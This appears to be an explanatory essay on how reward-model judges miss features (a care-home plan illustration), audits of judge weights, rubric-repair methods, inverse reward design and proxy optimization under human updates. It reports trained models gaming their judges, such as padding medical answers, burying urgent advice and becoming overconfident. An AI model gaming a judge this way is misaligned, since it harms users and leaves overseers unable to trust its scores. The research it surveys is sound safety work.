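Suppose the true value of a care-home plan is comfort + safety + choice, and the judge counts only comfort and safety. Its bias, meaning its score minus the true value, is then −choice. If optimization lowers the mark for choice from 9 to 1, the bias rises by 8 points. An evaluator that counts all three will show the judge's score rising relative to the true value. But an evaluator that also leaves out choice has the same bias, so the difference between the two scores doesn't change and the plan appears to have lost nothing.

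Researchers often look for this kind of difference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which hides some criteria at random during training, tracks the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger model from another family. It treats the stronger model's scores as the best available estimate of quality but notes that they are not ground truth. Using a model from another family makes shared mistakes less likely, but models trained on much the same human writing may still overlook the same things.

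*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers some evidence that related models share part of a gap. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grading, training cut appropriateness in half, a fall of 28.1 points. When a model from the same family as the training judge graded answers from the same trained models by the same physicians' criteria, the fall was only 8.2 points. A developer who relied on that model would have seen only a modest decline.

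Evaluators from different families can also disagree about whether training helped. The researchers showed DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna pairs of science answers without a rubric. Among the pairs where each reached a consistent decision, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model about 1% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna about 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have preferred the trained model's answers because they were fuller, even though they were longer. In medicine, both evaluators preferred the untrained model, which makes that result more convincing.

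Human involvement helps, but it was limited in these studies. Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, so the medical result does not depend on a language model deciding what matters. A model still applied the criteria, and on a large set of physicians' labels it agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand. GPT-4o detected invented figures well but missed some messages that encouraged unsafe behavior, so the true rates of such messages may be higher than those in the table.

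The constraint experiment has the most reliable measurement, because a program counted the failures and could not share the judge's blind spot. But programs can check only what someone has specified in advance, such as a word count or a keyword. No comparable program can tell whether residents still run their own lives.

The measured losses are not a complete list of what was lost in training, because all of these evaluators checked only for losses the researchers had thought of. They also judged answers one at a time or in pairs, so they would have missed a loss of diversity across the whole set.

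### What nobody optimized

In these studies, models wrote medical advice, scientific explanations, advertisements and other short texts, and evaluators judged the writing. Goel and colleagues trained a model on research plans, but they too graded the content of the plans rather than what would happen if someone carried them out. None of the studies had a model search for plans that would bring about radically new outcomes.

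The most dangerous features for a judge to ignore are those that ordinary examples never vary. Padding a medical answer, for instance, does not change whether its reader is conscious, free to leave or really content. These experiments can show a model sacrificing a familiar quality for a higher score, as a care home might sacrifice residents' independence for safety, but they cannot show whether a stronger search would find something like the sedation plan, or whether a judge would accept it.

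These results could understate or overstate the problem for such plans. The trained models had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest systems of late 2026 are likely to have, and could produce only text of limited length. A more capable model with more freedom might find much worse ways to raise its score. But some of the judges were also weak. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with a better judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality. A strong judge might also be more likely to reject a bizarre plan that openly described its effects than to mark down an answer for being too long.

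## Can a missing feature be found, and does adding it solve the problem?

Researchers measured the losses in those experiments because they already suspected what might be lost. A developer who knows that a judge ignores residents' choice can add a line about it to the rubric, or collect comparisons in which choice varies. Discovering that choice is missing is harder. Soares described this as an open problem, asking how a system given a set of rated outcomes can identify the dimensions on which the ratings give little information, so that it can ask its operators about them.

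### Why a system may ask about the wind first

Listing the things that never vary in a dataset is easy, but the list has no useful order. Examples of care homes may never differ in whether residents are conscious, whether the home stands on a hill or which way the wind blows. The data contain no evidence about the value of any of these, so a learner that relies on the data has no reason to ask about consciousness first. Soares's imagined system therefore spends its first weeks asking about wind and elevation. People would ask about brains first because they already know much about what other people care about.

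Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or having the system consult a model of its operators. A sufficiently good model of people would already imply that they care more about brains than about breezes, so the difficulty would be getting the system to use the model correctly. Language models are now a rough version of such a model. The order of the questions should also depend on the plans, because there is no point in asking about a condition that no available plan can change.

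Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* explains why asking more questions of the usual kind may not help. Many learning systems query cases near the boundary of the concept they have learned. In the tank parable, the program has learned to measure brightness, so it would show its owner random patterns of medium brightness. The owner would see no tanks and answer "not a tank" every time. These answers would change the program's brightness threshold without revealing that it had learned the wrong concept.

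The program needs to detect when a second concept fits the same photographs. The essay suggests generating new examples of the learned concept and testing whether anything distinguishes them from the real ones. A developer could generate plans that the care-home judge scores highly and compare them with the training plans. If residents make choices in all the training plans but in few of the generated ones, the comparison can reveal the difference even if no one has thought to look for it. The essay also suggests blocking the learned concept to see whether the program can learn a different one from the same examples.

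A commenter on the essay argues that a fairly capable reasoner could predict how a person would classify an ambiguous picture, so the main problem is getting the system to ask. Another replies that a system still learning what its users want can't assume it has that ability. Tests of current language models partly support the first commenter, since the models often had the relevant fact available but failed to act on it.

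### Measuring the weights

An audit can estimate a judge's weights directly. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, studied a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF, which contains 160,800 pairs of texts. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the training was meant to reward, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted

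score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (*β* for each feature the text has) + error.

Each *β* estimates how much the score changes when a text has that feature and the other listed features stay the same. For harmlessness, it was 2.09 in the trained model and −0.85 in an earlier version not trained on HH-RLHF. For eloquence, it was 0.81 in the trained model, down from 1.40 in the earlier version.

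This method estimates weights only for features that are on the list and that vary. The separate effects of features that move together are hard to estimate, so the researchers followed standard practice and dropped any feature whose variation was more than 80% predictable from the others. Expressed and real contentment move together, so an audit of the care-home judge might drop the one that matters.

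Editing a text can separate features that normally occur together. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 medical answers that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each answer, removing everything needed to meet the criterion from one and only unrelated generic statements from the other.

| Judge | Still marked as met after losing the required content | Still marked as met after losing generic statements |
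|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The two columns differ by 11 and 25 points, so the required content had some influence, but most answers kept their credit without it. A developer could run the same test on the care-home judge by changing only the sentence about who decides when residents get up.

The test works only if the edit removes what it is meant to remove. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found 32% of them in more than one place, so deleting one sentence often leaves the fact in the text. A judge that reacts properly to an edit in an ordinary plan may also fail to react to one in an extreme plan.

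Someone must also choose which features to edit. *BiasReducer* (2026) works from seven predefined attributes, including length, formatting and confidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which starts from another short list, found that judges preferred answers with a visible structure 89.5% of the time. It traced such preferences to imbalances between the winning and losing answers in training data. Both lists consist mostly of features that researchers had already found judges rewarding, and neither would include residents' choice.

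Newer programs can propose features themselves. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, tested them with edited texts and found six suspicious preferences, including one for polished or prestigious language. *UNMASK* (2026) rediscovered several known biases in preference data, such as those involving length, without starting from a list of them.

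Both programs look for features that accompany higher or lower scores or approval. That is a good way to find something a judge rewards by mistake, but it can't find a variable the judge ignores, because that variable doesn't affect the score. *UNMASK* had a related problem on one part of its data, where none of 95 candidate features made a significant difference. It could not determine whether the answers had no superficial differences that mattered or had differences that its candidates couldn't express. To find a feature the judge ignores, somebody has to name one that ought to matter and show that changing it doesn't change the score.

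### When several judges agree

Disagreement between judges can reveal a gap that no single judge reveals. Suppose three judges weight expressed and real contentment differently, but each judge's two weights add up to 4. All three then fit the training comparisons perfectly.

| Weights on expressed and real contentment | Residents are fairly content and say so | Residents learn to sound delighted |
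|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 and 2 | 20 | 24 |
| 4 and 0 | 20 | 48 |

The judges' scores are close for the ordinary plan and far apart for the staff-run plan, so a developer can tell that a person should read the staff-run plan. Comparing each plan's lowest score would also select the ordinary plan, by 20 to 12. But if all three judges give residents' choice no weight, they all score the staff-run plan higher, by 17 to 15, and their agreement looks like good evidence for it.

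Judges that start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons are likely to share such gaps. Using different language models helps, since reward models built from Llama and Gemma inherit different values. But even models from different developers can make the same mistakes. In 26% of pairs, the reward model in *SEAL* scored the answer people had rejected above the one they had chosen. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people's choices in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but in only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that the two models shared an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differed from people's. Some of the human labels were noisy, so not every disagreement was a model error.

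Extra judges help more when their errors are more independent. If each of three judges overlooks a rigid timetable 70% of the time and their misses are independent, all three overlook it 34% of the time. If they always miss the same plans, the figure stays at 70%. In the clinical tests, repeated votes, new wording and automatic prompt optimization changed how readily judges flagged a note, but none of them made the judges good at telling notes with omissions from complete ones.

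### Listing what should be there

Fox and colleagues improved detection by replacing the general question of whether anything is missing with a check for each fact. Their pipeline first lists the facts established in the consultation, such as an allergy to clindamycin, then checks separately whether the note records each one. The researchers also ran a program that revises prompts automatically, and it produced a single prompt that uses much the same procedure.

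| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gives scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List, then check each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same procedure in a single call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single call catches more omissions and costs about a tenth as much when there is one note per consultation. The pipeline raises fewer false alarms, and each of its warnings states which fact is missing and how serious the omission is. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the pipeline would flag about 25 of those 100 along with 24 complete notes, while the single call would flag about 37 along with 56 complete ones. A physician on the research team reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which method had reached which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time.

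Most omissions still go undetected. Both methods also fail when another part of the note repeats the missing fact, for instance when the final assessment cites an examination finding that the examination section no longer records. Strong selection would favor plans whose omissions the checker misses. If a model writes three care-home plans that hide a loss of choice and a checker has a 24.6% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one passes is between 75% and 99%, depending on how independent the misses are.

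A care-home plan has no transcript to draw the list from, but a developer could ask a language model, before it sees any plan, what a plan for people's daily lives should settle. The judge would then check whether each plan answers questions such as who decides when residents get up. This uses the model's knowledge of human values where it is most reliable. The list will probably include choice and privacy, but it might omit consciousness, which people seldom think to mention. None of these studies tested the method on plans.

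### Optimizing in a sandbox

A developer can also run the whole search without carrying out any plan, then inspect what changed. This reveals changes that no fixed set of examples contains. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against a repaired judge, and reporting how much length, confidence and flattery changed as well as whether the answers were correct.

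The trial has to optimize plans as strongly as the real search does. With the invented care-home plans described earlier, a trial that compared only four plans would falsely reassure the developer. The developer must also measure the right features. Showing someone a sample of winning plans beside ordinary ones and asking how they differ reduces the need for a list of features, but that person can still miss anything that neither set of plans describes.

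### When a repair moves the problem

A developer who finds a fault may still fail to fix it. Lamparth and colleagues describe one such failure, reward bias substitution, in which optimization shifts to another feature after the developer corrects the first. In their main experiment, they trained a small Llama model against a reward model for 600 steps. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens to discourage long answers. They repeated each setting four times.

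The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and fewer of the answers to open-ended factual questions were correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have thought the repair had worked.

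Many repairs estimate how strongly a score depends on length and subtract that part:

repaired score = original score − *g* × length.

The developer estimates *g* on an audit set, so the subtraction guarantees that the repaired score no longer depends on length in that set. But training produces different answers, for which the right value of *g* may be different. The repaired score may also depend on features such as confidence in a way that hardly mattered before. So no score on a fixed audit set can certify a repair. The developer can tell whether the repair worked or another feature took the place of length by measuring the optimized model's outputs and tracking other features as well as length. The researchers reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none reported this evidence.

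*RewardExplainer* trained reward models to resist the preferences it had found, which improved benchmark results for all three models tested. Those gains do not show what would happen if a language model were trained against the repaired models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence despite earlier work on all three. Their method reduces the simpler biases, but they class others as resistant to it.

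Adding a missing feature can also move the loss to another feature the judge ignores. Suppose a care home needs ten more hours of supervision a week for full marks on safety, and the judge ignores both time for residents' own choices and time spent keeping lonely residents company. Company slightly improves comfort, which the judge does score, so the highest-scoring plan takes the ten hours from choice. After the developer adds choice to the score, the highest-scoring plan takes them from company instead. If residents valued an hour of company twice as much as an hour of choice, adding choice to the score would double their loss.

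### Rubrics that change

One response is to keep adding criteria as training reveals new problems. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from the model in training with answers from either the original model or the version from the previous step. At each step, a language model looks at eight pairs of answers to a prompt, finds differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. About eight of these criteria remain after it removes duplicates.

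They support the method with a bound on the error in a training step:

error ≤ *G* × (total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric),

where *G* depends on how sensitive the model's answers are to its internal settings. If the missing criteria have weights of 5 and 3, adding the first reduces the total from 8 to 3 and tightens the bound accordingly. The researchers do not expect the total to reach zero. Their instructions tell the language model to base every new criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge. If residents' choice disappears during training, a comparison with the original model can reveal the loss. If the loss is gradual, a comparison with the previous step may show almost nothing. And a feature that neither answer mentions cannot produce a criterion.

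The system in *MetaRubric* revises rubrics between stages of training, but for a different purpose. It targets criteria that judges mark as met when the required content is absent. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. An answer that merely notes regional differences gets credit anyway. The system rewrites vague criteria, gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails, and scores each criterion as

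min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

An answer gets no credit for a requirement it doesn't cover, however highly the judge rates the rest. Fan and Yoon keep the original rubric's requirements so that revisions don't drift toward whatever the model already does. This also prevents the system from adding residents' choice to a rubric that never mentioned it.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs rubrics before training starts. An attacker writes an answer that earns full marks but contains a serious defect. If a separate quality judge confirms the defect, a reviser changes the rubric to penalize it, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubrics identified the preferred answer 77.1% of the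 time, compared with 72.8% when the system wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric. But the same language model serves as attacker, judge and reviser, so if it doesn't classify a loss of choice as a defect, the process won't add a penalty for it.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric as written but hides a random part of it at each training step, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria, to keep the model from relying on one easy criterion. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The method works less well when several criteria repeat the same requirement. If there are three such criteria and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. A variant therefore hides similar criteria together.

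| Method | Reported result | Whether it can add a requirement missing from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | Up to 8% better than fixed rubrics | Yes, if two answers differ in it |
| Fan and Yoon | 6.0 to 20.4 points more accurate on questions about medical research | No |
| Yang and colleagues | 77.1% of preferred answers identified, against 74.0% for the best rival; best training results in 13 of 15 settings | Yes, if the attacker finds it and the quality judge objects |
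| *Rubric Dropout* | Up to 3 points better on medical questions and 7 on research questions, late in training | No |

The results come from different tests, so we can't use them to rank the methods. They suggest that better rubrics slow the damage but don't stop it. In one science run of *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, 18.0 points when training hid about 30% of the criteria, and 16.4 points when it hid about 50%.

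### Acting when the judge may be wrong

A system can also allow for its objective being incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the objective a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, prefers dirt paths to grass and tests the robot in a world with only those two terrains. She doesn't consider lava, so her objective doesn't penalize it. The real world contains lava, and a robot that takes her objective literally drives straight through it.

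The robot in their model assumes that a designer is more likely to write an objective if it leads to good behavior in the test world:

probability of writing an objective ∝ e^(*β* × true value of the behavior it produces in the test world),

where *β* represents how good the designer is at this. Since the test world had no lava, an objective that penalizes lava heavily would have produced the same behavior as one that ignores or rewards it. Alice's choice is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot remains uncertain about its value. It samples many objectives that fit the evidence and chooses a route that does well under the worst of them. In the simulations, this robot avoided the lava.

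Averaging over the possible objectives would not have the same effect. In this example, the familiar plan is the home where residents set their own routines. Compared with it, the staff-run plan gains 2 marks for comfort and safety and loses 8 for choice. A new plan, in which residents also hire their own carers, gains 1 mark for choice and is otherwise the same as the familiar plan. If the weight on choice could be −2, 0 or 2, the two plans compare with the familiar one as follows.

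| Weight on choice | Staff fix every routine | Residents also hire their carers |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +18 | −2 |
| 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | −14 | +2 |
| Average | +2 | 0 |
| Worst case | −14 | −2 |

The staff-run plan wins on average, as it does with a judge that ignores choice. In the worst case, the familiar plan is best, with a score of 0. That second result depends on scoring plans against the familiar one. If the system used the original marks and considered weights from 0 to 2, the worst case for both plans would be a weight of 0, and the staff-run plan would win 17 to 15. The researchers tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing new routes with typical behavior in the test world.

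Caution also rules out the new plan, which residents might love. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises too, such as a giant pot of gold. Some outside knowledge reduces this problem. If the system can use a language model to establish that more choice is very unlikely to harm residents, it can drop the negative weight. The new plan's worst case then rises to 0, level with the familiar plan, while the staff-run plan still scores −14.

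The method also depends on recognizing that something is new. In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers from its sensors. It still avoided lava when it reasoned from those numbers directly. The task became much harder when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because some lava was labeled as a target before the robot considered its value. Novelty can be hidden in the same way when a care-home plan describes sedation as routine evening medication. The true objective must also be among those the robot considers, and the experiments considered only weighted sums of features.

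Asking questions can recover some of the lost opportunities. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up a flight-booking program. She would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight but forgets to include this, because the program never wrongly picks one in her tests. Plain inverse reward design can detect that her view of overnight flights is unknown, but not what it is. The active version asks her to choose between two objectives, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which reveals the missing preference. With simulated users, as few as five answers to small questions like this gave better results in new situations than the plain method. But the program could ask about overnight flights only because they were already on its list of features, so this method doesn't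 settle what belongs on the list.

### Holding the rest of the world still

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that must leave every unmentioned feature unchanged. If the proxy values the mentioned features as people do while the others stay fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The problem described by Theorem 1 does not arise, because the optimizer cannot take resources from an ignored feature.

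Holding the missing features fixed can be safe but useless. In the content example, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, so their squares already use 98 of the budget of 100. If they can't change, the best that remains for revenue and engagement is 1 each. The system can't improve anything, although people would gladly give up a little diversity for much more revenue. It is also hard to hold unknown features fixed. A system can try to limit its effect on everything, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

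In the model, people can also change the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system might cut diversity enormously for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react. The only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. Regular updates do help if the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned feature only when this frees resources for a mentioned one, and if the proxy contains the features with the highest sensitivity (the utility they add per unit of budget). Small improvements in the proxy then always improve true utility, as long as people update the proxy before the order of sensitivities changes.

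Combining the two ideas works better than using either alone. At each stage, people put the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity in the proxy, and the system holds the rest constant. In the content example, a feature's sensitivity falls as its value rises, so revenue and diversity can form the first pair. With the other two features fixed, the squares of revenue and diversity can total at most 50, and the system moves both to 5. It then does the same with engagement and well-being.

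| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After the first pair | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After the second pair | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure approaches the best possible state when each extra unit of a feature adds no more utility than the last and uses at least as many resources. But the system must move slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their updates. People must also know how sensitive every feature is, including the ones outside the current proxy, so the procedure helps developers who know what matters but can't put it all in one score. A developer who has never thought of residents' consciousness would not know to hold it constant or to include it later.

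### Whether to search for the best-scoring plan at all

The alignment researcher Alex Turner would abandon designs in which one part of a system searches for the plan that another part rates highest. Such a system aims at high ratings, which differ from good results wherever the judge is wrong, so it has an incentive to find the judge's mistakes. The more plans it can consider, the more likely it is to find one. A developer who relies on this design must build a judge that never gives a terrible plan an excellent score, which Turner thinks people should not try to do.

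Turner compares two children. One cares only about whether his mother would judge that he is working hard, so fooling her is as good as working. The other cares about working hard. He may sometimes misjudge a plan, but he doesn't look for plans that he will misjudge. On this view, people who choose sensibly think of a few plans, improve them and pick one, rather than searching every possible plan for the one that would impress them most.

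One critic replies that somebody has to instill the second child's values, and that this can go wrong too. A child whose mother wanted him to value hard work might learn to value difficulty instead, and take harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Considering only a few plans doesn't guarantee a good choice either, since the process that produced them may already favor the wrong thing. Turner answers that values can be imperfect without being disastrous, because they guide the search and are not its target. The critic accepts this for small imperfections, but not for a system that has learned to value pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds.

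The reply seems stronger for ignored variables. A judge that gives choice no weight can prefer the staff-run plan without being fooled, because the plan really is better by the judge's standards. A system that sincerely valued only comfort and safety would prefer the same plan. Turner's proposal could reduce the harm by making the search less extreme, but it would not add the missing value.

Turner also exempts using a judge to shape a model during training, arguing that the trained model need not be seeking high scores itself. That may be true, but the medical models learned to bury urgent advice in 11,000 characters of text through this kind of training.
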